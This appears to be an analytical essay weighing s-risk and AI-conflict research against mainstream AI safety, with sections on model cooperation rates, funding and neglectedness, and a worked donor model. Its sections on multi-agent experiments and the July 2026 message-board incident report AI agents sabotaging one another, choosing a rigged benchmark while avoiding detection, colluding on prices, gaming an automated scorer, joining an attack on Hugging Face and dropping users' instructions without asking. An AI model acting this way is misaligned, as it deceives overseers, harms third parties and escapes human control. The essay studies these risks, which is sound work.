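*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials in total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Models played against each other and against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

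| Model | Developer | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku (two models) | Anthropic | 39–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% |

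For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once. The trend across model generations was mixed. Google's models became more cooperative and OpenAI's small models became less so, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4o Mini. Affonso found that which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. This suggests that cooperation depends a lot on training choices, which is encouraging for efforts to influence it.

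The models also differed in why they cooperated. In a game of ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation looks like a way to earn trust that it could then exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. A war between powerful AI systems might also be like a last round, since the loser may never be able to retaliate. Cooperation that depends on future punishment would then be least reliable in the highest-stakes conflicts.

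The share of the prize that models asked for when bargaining was unrelated to how often they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. CLR is mainly concerned with failed bargaining, so a high cooperation rate is weak evidence about the risk it studies. Doing well in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also reflect skill at the game rather than willingness to cooperate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pitted language models against 240 classical strategies, and the models performed at least as well as the best of these, including tit-for-tat. They detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, though they adapted less well than people do.

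### Agents with incompatible instructions

Language models can behave quite differently when they have work to do. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. No copy knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

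All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own code so that the others wouldn't remove it. None of the people who gave the instructions would have wanted this, so it is a small example of unendorsed conflict. It also resembles what game theorists expect from private information, because no agent knew that the others had different instructions.

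In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the rest or the fight was never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

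This gives some support to the view that capable AI systems will learn to avoid fighting. However, the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. That is harmless when the agents can restore each other's access, but a first strike in a war may be impossible to undo. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

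Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of Affonso's 25 models but was one of the worst at ending these conflicts. The agents in the software experiment had to work out that there was a dispute, guess what the others wanted and think of a compromise, rather than choose between lettered options in a game whose rules they knew. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. If so, realistic tests are a better guide than the Prisoner's Dilemma to how AI systems will behave in a serious dispute.

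Some copies of Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing a convenient measure. Agents using collaborative game specification could be just as selective when they propose a shared model. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions without checking with their users. The tournament prevented further sabotage, but users might object if their agents conceded something important this way.

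All the agents in each run were copies of one model, which presumably made it easier for them to understand each other. Rival companies or governments would often use different models. The worst harm in the experiment was damaged software, so the results bear on the chance of unwanted conflict but provide hardly any evidence about suffering.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI agents can cause harm even when they are not in conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.), announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of failure by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way. In conflict, agents have different goals and end up worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, agents cooperate when someone else needs them not to.

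Anthropic's experiments include all three. When it asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, which is miscoordination. The fights over programming languages were conflicts. In another experiment, Anthropic told each of three to eight agents selling the same product to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they colluded, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

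Hammond and colleagues also listed seven factors that make such failures more likely, including two familiar from the theory of war: information asymmetries and commitment problems. The same factor can affect conflict and collusion in opposite ways. For example, sellers who can't trust each other to keep prices high will compete, which benefits their customers, but anything that made the sellers' promises credible would end that competition.

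### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of unplanned interaction between AI agents involved collusion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For the investigation, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days.

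The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents all aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they organised large joint projects to find out how. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and many of the agents that accepted them delegated parts of the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Together, the agents achieved things that none of them could have alone.

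METR warned that its data were incomplete and that it had to analyse them using AI agents that were often unreliable. Anderson, who works at CAIF, noted that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. He also thought that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been especially willing to cheat.

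The incident is awkward for the case for cooperation research. CLR worries that AI systems will fail to cooperate, but the hundreds of agents here cooperated very well without anyone teaching them to bargain, and people would have been better off if they hadn't. However, these agents had nothing to fight over, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems won't fight. One agent's success at tricking the scorer didn't reduce another's chance of passing, and a general method for tricking it would have helped them all. Anthropic's agents had incompatible instructions and attacked each other within hours, even though they were copies of the same model.

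Anderson warned against treating collusion as the only danger, and expected different training to produce different failures. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer to the group. Rewarding agents for their contribution to a shared task might teach them to hide their work or claim credit for what others did. Competitive training might lead to threats and attempts to gain power over rivals. Correcting one failure can make another more likely. An agent that ignores what its peers want is harder to draw into collusion, but may be more willing to sabotage them when they get in its way.

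### The collusion objection and differential progress

The incident strengthens the objection that any research on cooperation between AI systems could help them act together against people. Distrust between AI systems may give people some protection, because a system planning a takeover would risk betrayal by its partners. Methods that let AI systems inspect each other's code and keep their promises would remove this risk.

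These methods could also make threats more credible. Suppose a target loses 20 if it gives in to a threat, and 100 if it refuses and the threatener follows through. The target does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of follow-through is below 20%, so a threatener that seems only 10% likely to follow through will get nothing. If the threatener can prove that it has bound itself to follow through, the target does better to give in, and the threatener has a good reason to make more threats.

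The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) accepts that understanding other agents helps with deception and manipulation as well as cooperation, and that an agent that can commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a coercive threat. It therefore aims for differential progress, which means advancing abilities that increase welfare in a wide range of situations faster than related abilities that agents can use to harm others. CAIF has also funded a project at Uppsala University to measure the abilities that AI systems could use for coercion.

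This is a sensible rule for choosing projects, but it works only if funders can tell which abilities are which. The pricing experiment shows how they might misjudge them. The sellers communicated, found a deal that suited all of them and kept to it, so a test that scored only their combined profits would have counted this as progress in cooperation. The test would also have to count the customers' losses to catch the problem. Similarly, a test of bargaining between AI systems should include people who aren't taking part in the negotiation, and some opponents who make threats.

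By this standard, some of CLR's projects look safer than others. Preventing malicious personas gives AI systems no new way to make agreements, though systems that don't want to hurt each other might be slightly more willing to collude. Safe Pareto improvements are harder to classify, because the transparency they usually require could also help AI systems collude. General methods for making binding commitments seem the most dangerous, because they are as useful to cartels and extortionists as to parties to a peace treaty.

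A programme with harmful side effects might still be worthwhile. Suppose it reduces the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems by 0.2 percentage points but increases the chance that they jointly take over by 0.3 points. It does more good than harm only if the conflict would be more than 1.5 times as bad as the takeover. Someone who regards both as a near-total loss of the future's value, as many mainstream longtermists do, should reject the programme. Someone focused on preventing suffering might accept it, because a conflict in which AI systems carry out threats could involve far more suffering than rule by AI systems at peace with each other.

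## Counts of people and money

Neglectedness should be the easiest of the three factors to measure, because anyone can count people and money, but deciding which to include is hard. S-risk research covers vast suffering from any cause, while cooperation research covers conflict whether or not it would cause much suffering. AI safety includes much of both, but most of it is work on alignment and control. CLR belongs to all three fields, but a philosopher who writes about the moral weight of suffering may belong only to s-risk research, and an economist who studies how trading algorithms negotiate only to cooperation research.

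### The twentyfold advantage

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. Its more recent guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000.

If doubling the number of people working on a problem always solves another 5% of it, however many there are already, returns are logarithmic, which is the case where the three-factor formula works best. One more person would then increase a field of 50 by 2% and solve about 0.14% of its problem, but would increase a field of 1,000 by 0.1% and solve about 0.007% of its problem. If the two problems are equally important, an extra s-risk researcher, in the field of 50, does about 20 times as much good as an extra person in the field of 1,000. This ratio doesn't depend on the 5% figure, as long as it is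 the same for both fields, and it would be higher if the smaller field had fewer than 50 people.

80,000 Hours still recommends work on AI takeover far more strongly. This is consistent with the calculation only if it thinks s-risk research is more than 20 times worse on importance and tractability combined. It could hold that view, because it considers outcomes worse than extinction much less likely than extinction.

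### Why the ratio is unreliable

The two figures come from different years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2022 AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in technical research and another 100 in non-technical work such as governance. With 50 s-risk researchers that year, the ratio was 8 to 1, or 6 to 1 counting only technical AI safety staff. By 2025, the estimate for AI safety had risen to about 1,100. If s-risk research had grown at the same rate, it would have had nearly 140 people, and the ratio would still be 8 to 1. Such growth seems unlikely given CLR's recent history, but a ratio of 20 would be right only if s-risk research had not grown at all. The AI safety estimate may also be too low, which would make the ratio higher, since one commenter thought it left out dozens of organisations.

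The comparison also depends on who is counted. The s-risk count includes people who work on ethics, strategy or recruitment and never study AI conflict. Leaving them out strengthens the case for conflict research only if conflict's share of the expected suffering from s-risks is larger than its share of the people. Suppose only 20 of the 50 study conflict. The ratio of people working on alignment to people working on conflict is then 50, up from 20 for s-risks as a whole. But if conflict causes only 40% of the expected suffering from s-risks, the importance of the problem also falls to 40%, and the advantage is 20 again.

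The word "explicitly" excludes people who care about s-risks but have other jobs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's fundraising appeal for 2023, its former summer fellows have gone on to organisations including the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research and the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Some of them may reduce s-risks in their new roles without appearing in the count.

Logarithmic returns are also a doubtful assumption for such a small field. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but took only four fellows, because it wanted to keep its standards high and supervise the fellows well. The field therefore seems to lack experienced researchers more than interested beginners. The formula might greatly overestimate what an extra beginner would achieve and greatly underestimate what someone able to train four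 others would achieve.

### CLR's budget and staff

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent nothing in 2013, when volunteers did all its work, and $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* (2026). By 2023, it was spending millions of dollars a year, but a funding shortfall led it to cut that year's planned budget by 30%. Staff took voluntary pay cuts, and the savings gave CLR enough money to last six months.

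The Center on Long-Term Risk then set three fundraising goals. With $750,000, it could last nine months, long enough to seek a grant from a large funder. With $2.17 million, it could last a year and reverse some of the cuts, and with $3.18 million, it could last 15 months and hire a little. The smallest goal implies spending of about $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year, after the cuts, which would put the original plan at roughly $4.3 million.

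CLR's more recent difficulties have been with staffing. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research. CLR kept running its essential programmes for people interested in s-risks but gave other community work less priority.

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and hold 12 months of reserves. The $400,000 is only the unfunded part of the budget, so comparing it with other funders' total spending on AI safety would make CLR look much smaller than it is. The reserve target is twice what CLR had in early 2023. If CLR reaches that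 target, finding and keeping senior researchers may be a bigger constraint than money.

CLR depends on a few institutional donors. These include the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic Ventures and two major funders of mainstream AI safety, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of CAIF, which Macroscopic also funds. Because of these connections with CLR, support from Macroscopic and CAIF is weaker evidence that outsiders value the work.

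### Money for cooperation research

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic. It chooses projects by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and judges neglectedness by asking, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would be unlikely without its support.

CAIF's question can have a different answer from a headcount. Suppose ten people study price-fixing by shopping agents and ten study threats between powerful AI systems, so the two topics look equally neglected. If online retailers are about to hire 50 people to work on price-fixing, a grant for that topic will mostly produce results that would have arrived a little later anyway. If nobody else plans to study threats, a grant for that topic might produce results that would otherwise never exist. CAIF's question is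 closer to what a donor needs to know, but answering it requires forecasting what others will study.

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed 12 grants for projects running between 2021 and 2026. The grants were worth $2.72 million, £176,370 and €172,000, a total of a little over $3 million, or about a fifth of the founding commitment. The foundation later granted 639,830 Swedish kronor to the Uppsala project on coercion.

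The two largest grants were for $500,000 each. One helped the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the game theory of cooperation, including how to avoid catastrophic failures between AI systems. The laboratory's research is close to CLR's. The other went to researchers at Stanford University who study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. A smaller grant of $134,175 paid for a contest in which 117 teams submitted AI agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. None of the 12 summaries mentions suffering, so counting all of CAIF's money as s-risk funding would make s-risk research look much less neglected than it is.

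The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has recently been looking for more donors. Its job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), sought someone who could build "a diversified funding base". Fernández Ashman's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker was due to start in October 2026, after two years at the UK's AI Security Institute. CAIF's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* (2026) offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no longer pays tuition or living costs, so a student whose university doesn't cover these would struggle to enter the field this way.

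Meanwhile, larger organisations have become interested. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invites proposals in four areas: realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, the systems agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments, and human oversight. Each project can receive up to $1 million over one or two years. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

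The full call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF)'s *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, lists conflict among the dangers and cites earlier work by Clifton and by Conitzer and Oesterheld, but none of its four areas is specifically about spite, threats or failed bargaining. Its funders expect market forces to solve some problems and want to pay for research on the rest, which applies CAIF's definition of neglectedness. They planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. In late October, CAIF's blog still listed none, so outsiders could not tell how much would go to research on the conflicts that worry CLR.

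### AI safety funding as a whole

The best recent estimate of total funding comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main donors and how much they give. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Field | People | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-risk research | Fewer than 50 (2022) | About $3 million a year at CLR (implied by its 2023 appeal) |
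| Cooperation research | 11 staff at CAIF, plus the academics it funds | $15 million commitment to CAIF (2021); call for up to $10 million (2026) |
| AI safety as a whole | About 1,000 on alignment and control | About $566 million (2025); about $1.85 billion expected (2026) |

The whole $10 million call is about 0.5% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million that year to an organisation called Resolution. Nor is $10 million especially large for a call for research proposals. The UK government's Alignment Project had over £27 million for about 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

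The totals are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some donors give to others on the list, so the same money can be counted twice. Forecasts also change quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lowered its forecast of Longview's 2026 giving from $350 million in an earlier edition to $200 million in the November edition. The list includes only grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, says companies invest a significant amount in safety research.

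Counting money instead of people changes the ratio a lot. If each of 50 s-risk researchers costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the field spends $7.5 million a year. AI safety received about 75 times as much in 2025 and might receive nearly 250 times as much in 2026. An analyst could report that s-risk research is 6, 20, 75 or 250 times as neglected as mainstream work, depending on the year and whether they count people or money.

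The higher ratios don't mean that s-risk research has become more valuable. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017, and the 2025 total is more than 60 times as large. Under the formula, if mainstream funding doubles while s-risk funding stays the same, an extra mainstream dollar does half as much good as before, while the good done by an extra s-risk dollar doesn't change.

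CLR and CAIF may also have much more money available soon, so the field's current neglect is a poor guide to how neglected it will be in a few years. Manifund estimates that Macroscopic gave $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give up to $100 million in 2026. Macroscopic's interests include AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. If a tenth of the $100 million went to cooperation, that would be more than three times CLR's implied yearly spending in 2023. The technology news site TNW reports a projection that people and institutions made rich by OpenAI and Anthropic could give about $37 billion a year to all causes. If 0.1% of that went to s-risk research, the field would receive $37 million a year, several times what it probably spends now.

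### Is research on malicious AI still neglected?

Clifton's overview for CLR described technical work on the worst kinds of misalignment as neglected. The amount of research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, is one test of whether this is still true.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) contributed to the original paper in 2025 and reported that, by the end of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had published follow-up research. Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting, the countermeasure CLR had worked on, could prevent reward hacking and the misalignment that results from it. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent such misalignment, since customers don't want a malicious assistant.

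By CAIF's test, CLR's contribution to inoculation prompting might be modest, because other researchers developed the method at about the same time and the world would probably have had it within months anyway. The original discovery of emergent misalignment is harder to judge. Someone else might have noticed it soon afterwards, but if CLR's collaboration brought forward the work of several large laboratories, a few researchers had far more influence than one would expect from the hours they worked. This would also mean that researchers can do a lot of good by making their field less neglected.

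The laboratories are interested in only part of what concerns Clifton. A company that wants to stop its model from insulting customers or sabotaging code doesn't need to ask whether the model would torture digital minds to win a dispute. Some methods will help with both problems, but the company has less reason to study behaviour that appears only when two powerful systems threaten each other.

Several parts of the work still look neglected. One is CLR's research on whether competitive training produces spite, which CAIF and the Foresight Institute have both supported. Only a small group of researchers, mostly at CLR and around Conitzer, has worked on safe Pareto improvements. The most neglected part may be research on which measures against s-risks could backfire and when they are safe to use. CLR planned to hire one person to continue this research, and much of it isn't public, so outsiders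 can't easily check or extend it.

General research on interacting agents is becoming less neglected because companies want to sell such agents. A donor who wants to fill a gap should probably consider funding research on bargaining failures and threats before test environments for AI marketplaces, unless those environments include threats.

### What the neglect might mean

An opportunity can be neglected because nobody has noticed it, or because people looked at it and decided it was weak. Neglect might also reflect different values. If most longtermists care less about preventing suffering than about creating flourishing, they will fund little s-risk research even if they think it would succeed. In that case, the lack of funding should not discourage someone with a downside-focused view.

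Suppose, as an invented example, that a donor thinks a research programme has a 50% chance of working. Well-informed funders who share the donor's values would turn down 40% of programmes that work and 80% of those that don't. If one such funder turns the programme down, the chance that it works falls to a third. If three turn it down independently, the chance falls to a ninth, which would reduce an eightfold advantage in neglectedness to less than twofold. But if they turned it down without examining it, or because they have other values, their decisions are not evidence of whether it works, and the chance is still 50%.

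Dickens's review is weak evidence against s-risk research. He decided not to prioritise a group of issues that included s-risks, digital minds and moral error. He saw no clear way to solve these problems before transformative AI arrives, and found it hard to weigh their importance. But his review was very broad and took only three months. He gave some topics only an hour and discussed this group only briefly. He also chose AI policy advocacy over technical research largely because it was more neglected, so he didn't regard neglect as a bad sign in general.

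Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, knew the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and wrote a testimonial for its 2023 appeal. He was glad someone was doing CLR's job and said nobody else was even trying. But he thought CLR had only occasionally made small amounts of progress that he could recognise, and had spent effort on what seemed to him obvious dead ends. CLR chose which testimonials to print and had reason to prefer flattering ones, so his criticism deserves more weight than the praise around it. A donor who shares his doubts about the research might still fund a different approach to s-risks.

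Two mainstream funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have supported CLR, so some people outside the s-risk community considered at least part of its work worth funding. The grants don't show that these funders would put s-risks ahead of extinction or want the field to be ten times larger.

CLR says that it is careful about how it discusses s-risks. This limits its outreach and also helps to explain why the field is small. In 2022, its staff had individual contact with more than 150 people who might contribute, and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could be very valuable. CLR expected growth to stay slow without wider outreach, and then lost several of the staff who might have done it. Many potential researchers and donors have therefore probably never considered the case for s-risk research, let alone rejected it.

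## A worked comparison of the two priorities

Every number in the following model is invented. The aim is to see how the factors combine and which of them change the answer.

Suppose a donor can give the same sum either to mainstream work, such as alignment research, or to research on AI conflict. Mainstream work lowers the chance of losing a good future by *a* and the chance of getting an astronomically bad one by *b*. Conflict research lowers these chances by *c* and *d* respectively. The bad future contains as much suffering as the good one contains happiness. The donor gives suffering *w* times the weight of happiness and assigns an empty universe a value of zero.

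Mainstream work is then worth *a* + *w* × *b*, and conflict research is worth *c* + *w* × *d*. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, conflict research does more good when:

*w* > (*a* − *c*) / (*d* − *b*)

### Three cases

Let *a* be 10, *c* be 2 and *d* be 0.5, in arbitrary units. Mainstream work is five times as good at protecting the good future, and neither kind of work does much about the worst outcomes. The weight at which the donor should switch depends on *b*:

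| Effect of mainstream work on the worst outcomes | *b* | Threshold weight on suffering | Threshold if mainstream returns halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Prevents nearly as many as conflict research | 0.4 | 80 | 10 |
| Makes them more likely | −0.5 | 8 | 4 |

If *b* is 0, mainstream work is worth 10 at any weight. Conflict research is worth the same when the weight is 16, because 2 + 16 × 0.5 = 10.

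With *b* at 0.4, conflict research is still better at preventing the worst outcomes, but only by 0.1. That lead has to make up for the same 8 units as before, so the threshold rises to 80. It would be 160 with *b* at 0.45 and 800 with *b* at 0.49. A campaigner for conflict research therefore has to show that it prevents clearly more terrible outcomes than the same money would prevent through alignment.

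A negative *b* could result from near misses, or from threats against AI systems that share human values. Conflict research then does better than mainstream work by 1 on the worst outcomes, and the threshold falls to 8. A donor with a weight of 12 would consider both kinds of work good and prefer conflict research. A donor with a weight above 20 would consider mainstream work harmful on balance.

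If *d* is smaller than *b*, no weight on suffering is high enough to favour cooperation research. Suppose alignment research turned out to be the best way to keep spite out of AI systems, so that *b* was 0.6. Mainstream work would then be better at preventing both outcomes, and even someone who cared only about suffering should fund it.

A donor who doesn't know *b* should average its possible values, not the thresholds. If *b* is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.5, its average is −0.05 and the threshold is 8 / 0.55, or about 14.5. Averaging the two thresholds, 80 and 8, would give 44, which is far too high.

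The threshold also depends on the assumption that the two futures are equally large. If the bad future contained ten times as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, the threshold would fall from 16 to 1.6, and if it contained a tenth as much, the threshold would rise to 160. These thresholds can't be compared directly with Gloor's 100 or 1,000, because those figures already account for how much happiness and suffering people can affect.

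The four effects are gains per extra dollar, so they already include neglectedness and shouldn't be multiplied by a staffing ratio. Growth in a field changes its effects. If mainstream funding doubles and returns are logarithmic, *a* and *b* both halve, which gives the last column of the table. Where mainstream work already prevents many of the worst outcomes, the threshold falls most, from 80 to 10, because mainstream work's lead on the good future shrinks and its deficit on the bad one widens.

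Conflict research can backfire too. If it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk of the worst outcomes by 0.5 and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, *d* is 0.2 on average. If *b* is 0, the threshold is then 40. If *b* is 0.4, conflict research is the worse option at every weight.

### Tiny probabilities

Suppose one unit is a millionth of a percentage point. A gift to conflict research then has a one in 200 million chance of preventing the terrible future, and a gift to mainstream work has a one in ten million chance of saving the good one. Either gift will almost certainly change nothing, so the case for making it depends on how much is at stake.

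Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a series of reports on how to set priorities, explains how this reasoning can lead to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims magical powers and offers you an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. The reasoning makes it irrational to refuse if you give the claim any chance of being true and the reward is large enough.

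One way to escape is to ignore very small chances. With a cutoff of one in 100 million, *a* and *c* still count but *d* doesn't, so conflict research loses at any weight. But this depends on how we group the gifts. A hundred such donors acting together have a one in two million chance of preventing the terrible future, well above the cutoff. Yet each does exactly what they would have done alone. A cutoff would also rule out some of the best-known mainstream arguments, including Bostrom's, which relies on a far smaller probability.

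It seems better to ask why a probability is small. The chance that one vote decides an election is tiny because there are many voters, although nobody doubts that votes decide elections. Similarly, one gift could have a tiny effect because it is a small part of a field that has a decent chance of making a difference. If the probability is above zero only because nobody could rule the scenario out, the donor is much closer to handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging. CLR's case is somewhere between these, since game theory describes how conflict could arise but no one has measured how often it would lead to vast suffering.

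Mainstream longtermists have a related problem. Rethink Priorities found that preventing an existential catastrophe is astronomically valuable only under a few assumptions about the future. A common one is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. If survivors instead faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, they could expect about 10,000 more years, not billions. A terrible future could also end early, but it might be more or less stable than a good one, in which case the two futures would no longer be equally large.

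### Attitudes to risk

In an expected value calculation, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of an outcome counts the same however likely that outcome already is. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst would reject this. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for such people, and it gives extra weight to the chances of bad outcomes.

Suppose the terrible future has a 1% chance, an empty universe 19% and the good future 80%. The calculation starts with the value of the terrible future, −*w*. It then adds the improvement from terrible to empty, *w*, multiplied by the square of the chance of an outcome at least as good as an empty universe (0.99²). Finally, it adds the improvement from empty to good, 1, multiplied by the square of the chance of the good future (0.8²). Without the squares, this would be the ordinary expected value.

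With the squares, a small cut in the chance of the terrible future counts 1.98 times as much as before, and a small rise in the chance of the good future counts 1.6 times as much, so the threshold falls from 16 to about 13. If the good future has only a 40% chance, the threshold falls to about 6.5. This kind of caution therefore strengthens the case for conflict research most when the outlook is poor.

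Rethink Priorities concluded that caution about bad outcomes makes work on existential risk more attractive, because a cautious person wants to avoid an existential catastrophe. This is true if nothing is worse than extinction, but if the comparison includes astronomical suffering, the same caution is a reason to move some effort from extinction risks to s-risks.

Other people are averse to achieving nothing, or to making things worse. They will dislike both priorities, but in this model they will dislike conflict research more, because it is less likely to make any difference. Rethink Priorities thinks this attitude is common, and that it tends to favour helping people who already exist over people who might exist. The attitude is hard to defend as altruism, though, because a future victim has no reason to care whether a particular donor can be confident of having helped.

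A donor might also be averse to ambiguous probabilities. Suppose *b* could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.4 and *d* anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5, with no good reason to pick one value over another. For a donor with a weight of 60, mainstream work is worth between −20 and 34, and conflict research between −10 and 32. If the donor judges each option by its worst plausible value, conflict research is better than mainstream work, but keeping the money is better than either.

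### When the sign of an effect is unknown

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that further research would narrow these ranges, summarising an argument that DiGiovanni developed at length in 2025. Someone who wants to do good impartially has to consider consequences for everyone, across all of space and time. Many of those consequences have never occurred to us, and we have only a vague idea of others, a problem DiGiovanni calls unawareness. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" describes a huge range of futures, because some misaligned systems would be far more spiteful than others.

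His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need some reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank one action above the other, or to rank them equally.
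- Our picture of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer conflict research to alignment research, or either to doing nothing. People can still act on honesty, compassion and other values that don't require adding up consequences across the universe, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

He concludes that the options are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. With the ranges above, conflict research could be anything from 44 units worse than mainstream work to 52 units better. Suppose a new method makes conflict research better by 1 unit in every case. If the two options had been equally good, this improvement would make conflict research the better choice. But the range only shifts to −43 to 53, so the donor still has no basis for choosing between them.

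*Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (Pablo, 2019) introduced forum readers to a draft academic paper in which Mogensen argued that many of effective altruists' priority rankings conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty. He focused on the indirect effects of our actions, which are overwhelmingly important and very hard to assess.

Work on either priority could backfire. DiGiovanni (2025) noted in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a memo for CLR, that AI safety work might make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk of human disempowerment, which it was meant to reduce. It might also raise the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. Conflict research might, for example, encourage AI systems to make higher demands or help them collude.

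### CLR's search for robust interventions

CLR has responded by looking for interventions that still seem good after allowing for considerations nobody has discovered. The memo uses a framework by Anni Leskelä to distinguish two kinds of robustness. An intervention is outcome-robust if pushing its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It is implementation-robust if the attempt would push the target that way without causing comparable harm elsewhere. DiGiovanni warns that people often establish one and assume they have established both.

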